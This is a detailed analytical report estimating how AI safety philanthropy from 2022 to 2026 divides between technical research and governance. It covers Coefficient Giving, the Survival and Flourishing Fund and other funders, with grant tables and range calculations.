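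To handle mixed recipients when dividing SFF's 2025 recommendations by cause, one analyst assigned each organization one or two causes after looking at its website. The minimum for a cause included only organizations that clearly did mainly or only that work. The maximum added the full amount for every organization that had it as one of two causes. The best guess was the midpoint. For AI, the minimum was $28.2 million, the maximum was $30.6 million and the midpoint was $29.4 million. The range was narrow because few recipients combined AI with another cause.

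The method works for technical and governance funding too, but the range will be wider because many more organizations do both. Nine of the same SFF recommendations are enough to show this:

| Group | Recipients | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Technical only | Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group, Eisenstat Research Program, Timaeus | $1.58 million |
| Governance only | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Centre for the Governance of AI, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $2.10 million |
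| Both | FAR.AI, METR, Center for AI Safety | $1.76 million |

Technical research received at least $1.58 million, or 29 percent of the total, and at most $3.33 million, or 61 percent. Splitting the mixed group's money evenly between the two sides gives the midpoint, 45 percent. These recipients are only an illustration, so the percentages are not an estimate for SFF as a whole.

A compiler can narrow the range with more information about the mixed group. Putting METR in a separate evaluations column removes $548,000 from the disputed money. McAleese's lists divide the Center for AI Safety's staff evenly, so the compiler could divide the center's $289,000 the same way, assuming technical and policy staff cost about the same. Only FAR.AI then remains in dispute, and the technical share is between 32 and 49 percent. The midpoint of that range is probably too low, because FAR.AI is mainly a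 technical organization and was only about to start its governance division. A compiler with such evidence should give a best estimate nearer the top of the range and explain why.

The minimum and maximum each assume that every mixed organization spends its whole grant on the same side, which is unlikely. They aren't a statistical confidence interval, and the true figure could still fall outside them if the compiler has put an organization in the wrong group. The range also covers only uncertainty about classification. In the example, $2.66 million of the $5.43 million depends on matching donations, so a table of payments could differ considerably from a table of recommendations. The compiler should calculate the range separately for commitments and for spread spending, and give the download date with both. Known omissions and lump sums of unknown type should have their own lines, so that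 a later compiler can replace them when the funders publish more.

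## Coefficient Giving's grants, 2022 to 2026

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, has published yearly totals for technical AI safety but apparently none for AI governance. Splitting its grants between the two therefore requires sorting its grant lists by hand or subtracting one of its totals from another. Hand sorting gives the best figures for 2022 and 2023, when the organization was still called Open Philanthropy. From 2024 on, its own totals are more complete.

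### Technical grants from 2022 to 2024

The hand-sorted figures come from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (Barnes, 2024), published that October. Barnes downloaded Open Philanthropy's list of grants, kept those under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and marked each as policy or non-policy. Barnes then sorted the non-policy grants into focus areas such as interpretability, evaluations and fieldbuilding, usually based only on the grant's name. The work took a few hours, and Barnes warned that it contained errors.

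On this count, Open Philanthropy had made $28 million of technical grants so far in 2024, with 68 percent of the money going to evaluations and benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models). Most of the evaluation grants came from one call for proposals on benchmarks for large language models. The other $9 million covered interpretability, robustness, alignment, forecasting, fieldbuilding and everything else. Barnes projected that technical funding outside evaluations would total $10.8 million for the full year, down from $43.4 million in 2023 and $62.1 million in 2022, a drop of 83 percent in two years.

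Barnes was worried about what the remaining money would achieve. The analysis separates "direct" grants, for research meant to make systems safer, from "investment" grants, which help later by training people or reducing uncertainty, and most of the money was for investment. Barnes argued that evaluations might give people an excellent understanding of when AI systems become dangerous without stopping anyone from building those systems or leading anyone to act.

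An Open Philanthropy staff member agreed in a comment with most of the analysis but not with that argument. People can learn from test results what a model can do and how quickly models are improving, and this may persuade them to put more effort into safeguards, including expensive ones. If that is right, evaluation grants work partly as governance grants do, by influencing the decisions of companies and officials.

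The staff member also objected to comparing 2024 with earlier years, saying that Barnes's $28 million was a modest underestimate because two months of the year remained and Open Philanthropy's website did not yet list some grants it had approved. Later figures were much higher. Coefficient Giving put its technical giving for 2024 at $46 million, and *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger 2025), the annual review by the organization's chief executive, gave roughly $50 million. Scaling the $28 million from ten months to twelve yields only about $34 million.

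The correction makes the fall since 2022 less steep. Berger put spending on benchmarks for AI agents at roughly $25 million in 2024. Subtracting that leaves $21 million to $25 million for other technical work, about twice what Barnes projected. The fall is then 60 to 66 percent, instead of the 83 percent implied by Barnes's projection. The remainder may still be slightly too high, because Barnes's evaluations category is broader than agent benchmarks. Either way, Open Philanthropy's spending on technical research other than evaluations shrank by more than half between 2022 and 2024, while public interest in AI was growing quickly.

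Another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy paid for much of its technical fieldbuilding through a separate program, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Barnes had downloaded only the AI category, so those grants are missing from all three years. Including them would raise fieldbuilding's share and might change the trend.

Longterm Wiki repeats an estimate, probably made from an incomplete list, that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. If Barnes's $43.4 million for technical work without evaluations is roughly right, that would leave less than $3 million for evaluations and governance together, which is implausibly little for an organization with a governance program. The estimate also happens to equal the figure for technical work in 2024, so readers can easily confuse the two.

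### Finding the governance grants

Barnes marked the policy grants but published a total only for technical research. Adding up the governance grants takes more than searching for one label, because Open Philanthropy put them under several headings.

Grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), for example, are listed under at least two headings. In November 2024, Open Philanthropy recommended $600,000 over three years for GovAI's general support. Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (November 2024)* lists this grant under Navigating Transformative AI, the main AI fund. Two more general support grants, totaling $2,995,207, followed three months later, and Longterm Wiki's *GovAI — General Support (February 2025)* lists them under Global Catastrophic Risks. A search of the AI fund alone would miss this larger sum. The grant descriptions also mention at least two other grants from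 the autumn of 2024. The wiki's automatic checks flagged a problem with both entries, so both need to be confirmed in Coefficient Giving's own database.

Some governance money comes from the fieldbuilding program, Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. Through this program, Open Philanthropy recommended about $2.3 million for ERA to run two fellowship programs on risks from advanced AI and a conference on technical AI governance. The program also paid $26,675 for a philosopher at Rutgers University to write a paper on how quickly AI capabilities might advance, which is forecasting research rather than training.

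In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank in Washington. This is the usual reference point for a large governance grant, and it is more than Open Philanthropy committed to all technical safety research in 2024. Spreading the grant evenly over its five years puts about $11 million into each of 2022 and 2023, but a table of grants approved from 2022 to 2026 would leave it out.

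Governance grants that are easy to identify from later years are much smaller. RAND's $6 million is among the larger ones, followed by GovAI's two grants of February 2025 and SeedAI's $1.6 million. Coefficient Giving told applicants to its latest governance call that grants typically ranged from $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, so a typical grant would total at most $4 million. Governance totals therefore consist mostly of many medium-sized grants, some of which the funder never publishes, while technical totals depend more on a few large grants that recipients are happy to announce.

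### What the September 2026 totals cover

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it had committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding work". It expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The description does not name governance, so the series cannot give the split by itself. Nor is it a series for technical research, since it includes fieldbuilding. For 2024 and 2025, the funder has published a separate figure for technical safety:

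| Year | Technical work | Technical work, security and fieldbuilding |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $62.1 million, without evaluations | – |
| 2023 | $43.4 million, without evaluations | – |
| 2024 | $46 million to $50 million, about half for benchmarks | $168 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | – | over $1 billion expected |

The table is a rough guide to the trend because the 2022 and 2023 figures are Barnes's and the others are the funder's. Technical giving more than tripled between 2024 and 2025, two years for which the figures come from the same source. Its share of the broader total rose from 27 percent to 45 percent, while the rest of that total grew from $122 million to $194 million.

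Part of the technical growth came from a call for research proposals in early 2025, on which Coefficient Giving planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months. Its 21 research areas included detecting models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, monitoring a model's internal activity, and testing the methods meant to constrain an untrustworthy model. None covered general benchmarks of what AI agents can do, which had received half of the technical budget in 2024. This suggests the money moved toward what Barnes called direct work, although the funder has not published how much of the $157 million was for evaluations.

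It is unclear whether the $122 million and the $194 million include governance. The description, taken literally, excludes it, but $122 million would then be surprisingly large for security and fieldbuilding in 2024. Berger wrote that information security had lacked a clear owner on the staff in recent years, so without governance, fieldbuilding would probably have had to receive about twice as much as technical research. The September announcement also gives Epoch AI as an example of a grantee that is scaling up, and one of the two people who recommended its grant was Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance at Coefficient Giving.

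In a May 2026 recruitment post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a staff member expected Coefficient Giving to move about $1 billion of Good Ventures' money in AI grants that year, and did not exclude governance from that figure. The September forecast for technical work, security and fieldbuilding is about the same size. The two forecasts may cover the same grants, or the funder's plans may have grown over the summer.

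If the series includes governance, then governance, security and fieldbuilding shared the $194 million in 2025. Governance could have matched technical work's $157 million only if security and fieldbuilding together received no more than $37 million, which is unlikely because the funder has a whole team for fieldbuilding. The result for 2024 is much less clear. Governance may have received more than technical work that year, since it needed only 38 percent of the $122 million to match technical work, or 17 to 20 percent to match technical work other than evaluations.

 

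If the series excludes governance, the public database is the only guide to how much governance received. For 2025, Manifund counted $324.3 million across 189 grants in the main AI fund and $85.0 million across 43 grants in the GCR Opportunities Fund. The main fund mixes technical and governance grants. Since all technical giving came to $157 million, at least $167 million of the main fund's grants must have gone to other work, such as governance, security or fieldbuilding. The two funds together exceed the $351 million by $58 million, so if none of the $351 million was for governance, at least that difference went to governance or to catastrophic risks other than AI.

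These minimums assume that the database and the announcements use the same dates and donors, which they may not. Berger wrote in 2025 that the database generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those other donors supplied about 15 percent of the organization's funds in 2024. The database also seems to lack many technical grants. Coefficient Giving counts more than 200 technical grants for 2025, which is more than the database lists under the main fund for all kinds of AI work. Missing technical grants would raise both minimums, because more of the listed money would then have to be for other purposes.

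Technical work probably received more than governance in 2025, but the margin is a guess. If all of the $58 million was for governance, technical work received 73 percent of the combined funding. If governance was instead included in the series and received half of the $194 million, the technical share was 62 percent.

### The large grants of 2026

Coefficient Giving's grants have become much larger. The average entry in its main AI fund was $1.7 million in 2025 and $3.2 million in the first ten months of 2026, even though the database omits several of the biggest grants. Coefficient Giving made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026. A few decisions therefore strongly influence that year's split between technical research and governance.

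| Recipient | Commitment | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | $160 million | Technical |
| Redwood Research | over $70 million | Technical |
| Epoch AI | $68 million | Evaluations or governance |
| Kairos | $50 million | Fieldbuilding |
| Jacob Tsimerman's institute | $10 million | Technical, with some fieldbuilding |

Resolution and Redwood are easy to classify. The institute for mathematicians, which the Fields Medal winner Jacob Tsimerman is setting up, is harder to classify because the research is technical but recruiting people to do it is fieldbuilding.

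Epoch AI is the hardest to classify. It will use its new funding to expand its benchmarks and its data on the AI industry, and to pay for new programs on the economics of AI. The benchmarks belong with evaluations, while the rest could count as governance. Epoch AI's *Support Us* page lists consulting work for the EU AI Office and a British government department, but also work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Epoch does not lobby or recommend policies, so its work counts as governance only in the loose sense that it informs officials.

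Epoch's page lists $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. This is almost exactly a third of the $68 million commitment, so it is probably the first of three annual payments. Two smaller grants from earlier in the year bring the listed total for 2026 to $26.1 million, compared with $8.6 million in 2025, $4.1 million in 2024, $7.1 million in 2023 and $2.0 million in 2022. Epoch's receipts therefore roughly tripled from 2025 to 2026, but a compiler who counted the full commitment in 2026 would record a jump to more than $71 million.

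Kairos supports university groups and runs SPAR, a part-time research training program. Its $50 million grant covers two years, and Kairos describes it as one of Coefficient Giving's largest commitments to AI safety fieldbuilding. Kairos has also begun to look for generalists who can run organizations and projects, so classifying the grant as technical work because of SPAR would ignore a good part of its plans.

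The five commitments total $358 million, with 67 percent for technical work, 19 percent for Epoch and 14 percent for Kairos. If Kairos is excluded and Epoch is counted as governance, technical work's share is 78 percent, or 73 percent if only the guaranteed $108 million of Resolution's grant is included. If Epoch is counted as technical, none of the five grants is for governance.

But the list is a poor sample of the year's grants. It covers a little over a third of the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit, and most of it comes from an announcement about technical work, security and fieldbuilding. Large research organizations also need computing power and highly paid engineers, so their grants are more likely to be big enough to attract notice. Dozens of policy grants of $2 million each could add up to as much as Resolution's without any appearing in a list like this.

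### Policy money in 2026

Coefficient Giving's recruitment pages are the best recent evidence of how much it intends to spend on governance. According to *Policy Advisor/Senior Policy Advisor, AI Governance and Policy*, a job advertisement that closed in October 2025, the governance team had eleven people and aimed to distribute "hundreds of millions of dollars in grants annually over the coming years". A new advisor who focused on grants would direct between $10 million and $30 million in the first year.

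Coefficient Giving then divided the team's work. *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced in July that Watney, who co-founded the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, would build a separate team for American AI policy. Muehlhauser's team became AI Governance & International Policy. It may still make some American policy grants, but Coefficient Giving hopes Watney will eventually take over all of them. From 2026 on, a governance total has to include both teams, but not everything Watney oversees, because he is also responsible for the Abundance & Growth Fund, which pays for work on housing and other subjects unrelated to AI.

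Coefficient Giving expected each new grantmaker to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, and sometimes substantially more, according to *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, its advertisement for Watney's first staff. Four grantmakers allocating $25 million each would add $100 million a year. These figures are based on expectations for people it had not yet hired, so they don't belong in a table with grants it has made.

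AI policy grantmaking has also influenced how Coefficient Giving handles its investments. According to Manifund, Coefficient Giving announced in October 2026 that it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation to keep their AI policy grants independent of any financial interest in companies the policies would affect. The charity reports that Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. An investment in an AI safety company could therefore be recorded under global health, and someone filtering for AI grants would miss it. It is unclear whether the $1 billion forecast for 2026 includes such investments.

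Coefficient Giving is probably committing more money to technical work than to governance in 2026. With Epoch counted as governance, technical work is $172 million ahead on the five large grants, and governance would have to be ahead by that much on the rest of the year's grants to close the gap. This could happen if the governance teams have already reached their target of hundreds of millions a year and most of the remaining money in the September total is for fieldbuilding. But technical giving was $157 million in 2025 and growing fast, so technical work probably also receives money outside the five large grants.

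The lead may narrow in 2027. Applications to join Watney's team closed on 2 August 2026, so its new grantmakers had little time to recommend grants before the end of the year.

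## Grants by the other large philanthropic funders

Apart from Coefficient Giving, most philanthropic funders whose grants outsiders can classify as technical research or governance lean toward governance. The main exceptions, such as Schmidt Sciences, are smaller. The OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy may give more than any of these funders in 2026, but neither has published enough to show which way it leans.

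### The Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025

SFF publishes every recommendation with its amount, so its split is the easiest to check. Manifund lists SFF's yearly totals, taken from a chart on SFF's homepage, as $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026.

SFF's split between technical and governance work results from many separate judgments about applicants. In 2025, twelve evaluators, whom SFF calls recommenders, estimated how useful each additional dollar would be to each applicant. Tallinn made similar estimates for the recommenders to decide how far to defer to each. Software combined these numbers into grants, and Tallinn could adjust the amounts afterward. The process generally favors applicants that at least one recommender is excited to fund over those that every recommender mildly likes.

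The recommenders also worked quickly. Mowshowitz (2025) wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that in the 2024 and 2025 rounds he could not seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. The amounts therefore reflect the quick judgments of a dozen people and are weak evidence that SFF as an institution prefers one kind of work.

The table classifies the 20 largest AI grant recommendations in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list. It leaves out three biology projects and Metaculus, a platform for forecasts on all subjects. It also omits Medronho, which was due to receive $564,000, because the list does not describe its work.

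| Recipient | Recommended | Category |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | Governance |
| AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 | Governance |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1,607,000 | Governance |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,311,000 | Fieldbuilding |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | Both |
| RAND Technology and Security Policy Center | $1,022,000 | Governance |
| PIBBSS | $1,014,000 | Technical |
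| FAR.AI | $919,000 | Both |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $783,000 | Fieldbuilding |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $777,000 | Governance |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | $772,000 | Governance |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $756,000 | Governance |
| Oxford China Policy Lab | $719,000 | Governance |
| Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group | $706,000 | Technical |
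| Civic AI Security Program | $600,000 | Both |
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | Technical |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $572,000 | Governance |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $565,000 | Governance |
| METR | $548,000 | Both |
| Encode AI | $516,000 | Governance |

Palisade and the Civic AI Security Program are in the "both" group because they build technical demonstrations of what AI can do and show them to officials and the public. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong and an events venue in Berkeley, serves people in both technical research and governance. Tarbell trains and supports journalists, so fieldbuilding is the closest category.

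The 20 recommendations total $18.58 million, a little over half of the round. Governance accounts for $10.98 million (59 percent), technical work $2.31 million (12 percent), the "both" group $3.20 million (17 percent) and fieldbuilding $2.09 million (11 percent). Excluding fieldbuilding, the technical share is between 14 and 33 percent, depending on how the four mixed organizations spend their money.

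Some of the governance entries are debatable. The AI Futures Project mainly makes forecasts, and RAND also runs experiments. Dropping the AI Futures Project and moving RAND to the "both" group raises the top of the range to 45 percent, which still leaves governance ahead. Using a description of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from before it closed its technical program would give a range of 24 to 43 percent.

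SFF's unconditional funding leans further toward governance. Matching pledges, which depend on outside donations, make up 56 percent of the technical group's total but 29 percent of the governance group's. Without them, the technical share falls to between 10 and 22 percent. Some matching pledges require a lot of outside fundraising. For example, the Centre for the Governance of AI chose a rate of 25 cents per outside dollar, so it had to raise about $2.8 million by the end of September 2026 to claim its full $696,000.

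SFF's smaller recommendations don't reverse the result. They matter here because SFF often supports individual researchers and very small groups, so a list of only the largest grants could understate technical work. Nine clearly technical recommendations, including those for the researchers James Payor and David Lorell and the research group Timaeus, total $1.58 million. Six governance recommendations from the same part of the list, including those for the Center for Humane Technology, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and The Future Society, total $2.23 million.

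SFF divided its recommenders into a Main Track of six people, a Freedom Track of three and a Fairness Track of three. The Freedom Track's recommenders supplied 82 percent of the money for the three technical organizations in the table. The Main Track's recommenders gave those organizations a total of $280,000 and gave the governance group $4.58 million. If SFF had chosen three different people for the Freedom Track, technical work might have received much less.

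### The 2026 tracks and a second donor

SFF kept the same three tracks in 2026. Shapira (2026), a Main Track recommender, explains them in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*. The Freedom Track is about finding ways to avoid concentrated authority and to use AI to strengthen individual liberty and self-government. The Fairness Track is about giving more power to people who have little, resisting monopolies in AI development and including more of the world in decisions about AI. The Main Track covers these aims and everything else SFF cares about.

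None of the tracks corresponds to technical or governance work. A lab that builds privacy tools and a lawyer who defends free speech could both apply to the Freedom Track. The track totals also don't show how much money each theme received, because recommenders may support applicants outside their track. In 2025, the Freedom Track's recommenders directed $13.99 million, but applications that targeted freedom alone received $1.11 million.

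The same thing probably happened on a larger scale in 2026. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2026) estimated $10 million to $20 million for the Main Track, and SFF expected $2 million to $4 million for each of the others. Manifund reports these results as of mid-October:

| Source of recommendation | Expected | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $10 million–$20 million | $13.49 million |
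| Freedom Track | $2 million–$4 million | $31.22 million |
| Fairness Track | $2 million–$4 million | $8.02 million |
| Average of all recommenders | – | $10.40 million |

The last row is money that SFF's software allocated by averaging the recommenders' estimates with equal weight.

Tallinn is funding $34.10 million of SFF's 2026 recommendations, almost the same as the $34.33 million he funded the year before. SFF's total grew because Moskovitz is funding another $29.03 million, so the larger total is not entirely independent of Coefficient Giving, although different advisers chose the grants.

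The 2025 split does not reliably indicate how the 115 recommendations of 2026 divide, so they need to be sorted one by one. The 2026 round had a second donor with his own priorities, and SFF's sister company, which runs the process, declined to handle some applications that recommenders wanted to fund. The company does not want to support work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, which is more likely to exclude campaigners than interpretability researchers. It also asked an outside panel for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. In October, SFF withdrew its recommendation for John Wentworth, a technical alignment researcher.

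SFF's rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement should produce recommendations in November 2026, mostly outside AI safety. SFF has also announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for AI companies that inspect one another's security before they deploy models. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million for it. The inspections would be closest to evaluations, and a payout could noticeably change SFF's split for that year.

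### Funders that lean toward governance

Among the newer funders, the Astralis Foundation leans most clearly toward governance. Its named grantees include the European team of the Institute for Law & AI and the Simon Institute, which works on international governance. According to a job advertisement that Manifund cites, Astralis raised and deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months. By August 2026 it had "mobilized" more than $60 million that year and planned to reach about $100 million. It is unclear from the advertisement whether the mobilized money has gone to grantees, so the 2026 figure may not be comparable with grants.

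Astralis Foundation's 2026 call for proposals, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, supports the same reading. It offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can influence AI development, including by building their own leverage and helping the great powers coordinate. Some of the money could go to technical AI governance, since the call mentions independent evaluators and neutral parties that could verify international agreements. Applications closed on 23 October 2026, and final decisions may take eight weeks, so these grants may not appear in a list until 2027.

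Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit formerly known as Polaris Ventures, is collaborating on that call. It gave about $30 million in 2025 and plans to give up to $100 million in 2026, but the plan covers all of its causes, including animal welfare. The only AI program named on its staff page is AI governance, which has its own grants director. Macroscopic also funds work on AI welfare and on cooperation between advanced AI systems, and much of that work could be technical. Without a grant list, the program's name is only modest evidence that Macroscopic's AI funding leans toward governance.

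The Future of Life Institute, known mainly for its campaigns on AI policy, published its 2025 grants in July 2026, listing eight that total $7.08 million. The largest was $2.3 million for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, which could count as both technical research and governance. The next largest were $1.95 million for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a professional body, and $1 million for HITRECORD, a media company. The institute's only open program pays people who make videos and other media about AI safety. Its grants therefore lean toward governance and public outreach, and few appear to be straightforward technical research. Its doctoral fellowship, which could have added more technical research, is on hold.

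### Funders that lean technical

Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, mainly funds academic research. In 2025 it announced $10 million for 27 AI safety projects. Early in 2026 it added 21 projects on models that use extra computing time to work through an answer, but it published no total for them. It also ran three calls in 2026, on trustworthy AI, interpretability and safety in systems of several interacting AI agents, and had named no recipients by 1 November. Manifund estimates the foundation's funding for the year at $20 million. That amount is uncertain, but judging by the subjects of the calls, the funding almost certainly leans towards technical research.

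The AI Safety Fund belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (2025) says the fund began in late 2023 with more than $10 million to support safety research and independent, standardized evaluations. It paid out most of that in 2024 and 2025 and now appears to be winding down. Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn were among its other backers. A fund backed by AI companies may have less reason to pay for work on regulating them, but the fund's stated purpose is enough to explain its tilt toward technical research.

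The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave about $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, usually in 100 to 200 small grants. It was one of the few places where technical researchers outside universities and companies could apply at an early stage. Many trainees at MATS, the research training program, applied to it to continue their projects, so some of its technical grants were also fieldbuilding. The fund made only 20 grants, worth $1.2 million, in 2025 and closed in August 2026. Its managers said they closed it partly because policy-adjacent grants were difficult to make, which suggests that it had less room for governance than its name implied.

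Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, names both technical safety and governance as its primary focus. It started with about $0.9 million from LTFF and had published no grants by 1 November 2026.

### Funders whose split is unknown

Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024. Its total across all causes in 2025 was over $75 million. Recruitment material that Longview later removed gave a target of $200 million for 2026, but Longview has since promised only a substantial increase.

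Longview's Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organizations in its first nine months, but Longview has not published a split by category. Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* (2026) gives more detail about its public Emerging Challenges Fund, which received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025. That fund, which is now closing, also covered risks from other technologies and was very small compared with the grants Longview recommends to private donors, so even a full classification of its grants would not show Longview's overall split.

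Grants from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) are equally hard to divide between technical research and governance. Manifund's funder table lists an expected $40 million in giving for 2026, based on private communications, while its grants database lists an estimate of $25 million. AISTOF's contribution to UK AISI's Alignment Project is technical, but its size is unknown.

As of 1 November 2026, the OpenAI Foundation was the largest gap in the data. In June it said it was finalizing more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, and Manifund expects about $250 million for the year. The program covers biological defenses, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Governance is not one of these areas, so the program is unlikely to favor it strongly. But grants for vaccines or hospital cybersecurity would not be technical AI safety either, so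 the program could spend heavily without adding much to technical research or governance.

Lightcone Commons, the new joint grant round, had also published no results by that date. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that its organizers expected to distribute around $20 million. The organizers later raised this to about $45 million and planned to issue recommendations around 23 October. The round appears to have reached decisions, because Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, announced on 1 November that the funders would give it $275,000. That grant is less than 1 percent of the expected total and is for neither technical safety nor governance.

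Lightcone Infrastructure also runs a small fund for research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. The fund has awarded $132,000 in grants and $75,000 in prizes, all for technical research, and was due to move its second round onto Lightcone Commons.

In September 2026, the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund, which supports work ranging from cybersecurity to international agreements. Grantees of its parent foundation include Apollo Research and the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which suggests a mix of technical and governance work.

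### Amounts and leanings compared

The amounts for 2026 include both grants and plans. Confidence refers to the leaning rather than the amount. A dash in a year column means no comparable figure is available.

| Funder | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Evidence on category | Leaning | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFF | $33M | $41M | $35M | $64M | Individual recommendations | Governance in 2025; 2026 not sorted | High for 2025 |
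| Longview | – | About $30M or less | Over $60M | $200M target, since removed | A few details about its funds | Unknown | – |
| Macroscopic | – | – | $30M | Up to $100M, all causes | Program name and one joint call | Governance | Low |
| Astralis | – | – | Over $30M in first 18 months | Over $60M by August; about $100M planned | Named grantees and one call | Governance | Medium |
| AISTOF | About $7M with 2024 | Included in 2023 | $15M | $25M–$40M | Few itemized grants | Unknown | – |
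| Schmidt Sciences | – | – | $10M | About $20M | Project lists and calls | Technical | High |
| Future of Life Institute | – | – | $7.1M | – | List of eight grants | Governance and outreach | Medium |
| LTFF and successor | $5M–$6M | $5M–$6M | $1.2M | About $4M expected | Incomplete grant database | Technical | Medium |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10M in total | Included in 2023 | Included in 2023 | No new grants announced | Stated purpose | Technical | Medium |
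| OpenAI Foundation | – | – | $0 | Over $130M being finalized | Program headings | Unknown | – |
| Lightcone Commons | – | – | $0 | About $45M expected | One known grant | Unknown | – |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | – | – | About $10M a year | Broad list of subjects | Unknown | – |
| Manifund | – | – | $5.9M | $7.1M by 1 November | Public project pages | Not sorted | – |
| BlueDot Impact | – | Under $0.01M | $0.01M | $9.1M by 1 November | Grant program descriptions | Fieldbuilding | High |

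Planned amounts are especially uncertain. The Navigation Fund, technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb's foundation, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found little sign that the money had been given out, and the announcement is no longer on the foundation's website.

Company donations can also be hard to compare with grants. In October 2026, NVIDIA promised computing time that it valued at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Mercor, a company that sells training data for AI, has committed $5 million to technical safety research, partly in the form of working time from experts on its platform. Both contributions favor technical work, but neither gives laboratories its full announced value in unrestricted money.

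### Whether the other funders balance Coefficient Giving

In 2025 the smaller funders probably offset part of Coefficient Giving's tilt toward technical research. Its technical grants exceeded its governance grants by roughly $60 million under the assumption that puts its technical share at 62 percent, and by roughly $99 million under the one that puts it at 73 percent.

SFF's 20 largest AI grants included $8.7 million more for governance than for technical research. If the rest of its AI recommendations followed the same pattern, the difference for the whole round was about $14 million. If Macroscopic, Astralis and the Future of Life Institute gave only to governance, and Astralis deployed all of its first $30 million in 2025, the combined governance lead would be $81 million. Including Schmidt Sciences, LTFF and half of the AI Safety Fund's money would reduce that lead by about $16 million,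 to $65 million.

That would just cancel the smaller estimate of Coefficient Giving's technical lead, but the assumptions are generous. Macroscopic also funds other kinds of work, and some of Astralis's early money may belong to another year, so the offset was probably well below $60 million unless Longview's money went heavily to governance. Longview and AISTOF together gave about $75 million in 2025, enough to cancel the lead or remove the offset, depending on how the money was split between governance and technical research.

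If Macroscopic and Astralis meet their plans for 2026 and spend everything on governance, they could together give it up to about $190 million, counting their joint call once. That would be slightly more than the $172 million by which technical work leads governance among Coefficient Giving's five large grants of the year. But the OpenAI Foundation and Longview could give $450 million between them, and until they publish what that money paid for, their grants could put either technical work or governance ahead.

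## Field-wide totals, with government and political money

Since 2023, three compilers have tried to add up funding for the whole field rather than from a single funder. Their totals cover different periods and different kinds of money, and none includes a reliable split between technical research and governance.

| | Overview of 2023, updated January 2025 | Dataset of 2026 | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
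| Period | Up to 2024 | 2005 to June 2026 | 2003 onward |
| Entries | Large funders' grant lists, plus estimates | 79 | Over 4,500 |
| Total | About $80 million for 2023 from three funders | $763.6 million | $2.8 billion in August 2026 |
| Government money | Described but mostly not added | 44 percent of the total | UK AISI is the only government body among its listed sources |
| Technical and governance split | None | Partial | Tags made mostly by AI |

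### How the three totals were made

The 2023 overview uses the grant lists of Open Philanthropy and other large funders. It covers only work on severe risks from advanced AI, so it leaves out problems such as privacy and fairness. For 2023 it puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending at about $46 million, SFF's at about $30 million and LTFF's at $4.3 million. The LTFF figure is based on a guess that about two-thirds of the fund's grants concerned AI. The overview records a multi-year grant in the year the funder made it, which is one reason Open Philanthropy's total varies so much from year to year.

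It also estimates what companies spend. The author guessed the size of the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a London startup, and multiplied each by twice the median salary to cover benefits, offices and computing. The result was $32 million a year, with a range from $19 million to $54 million. Applying the same cost per person to McAleese's 2025 headcount for the three larger companies gives about $45 million, though pay has probably risen since the original estimate.

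The overview has a single category for AI safety, which includes both Redwood Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Its estimate for companies includes safety researchers but not policy staff, so adding it to the grants raises the total for technical research but not for governance.

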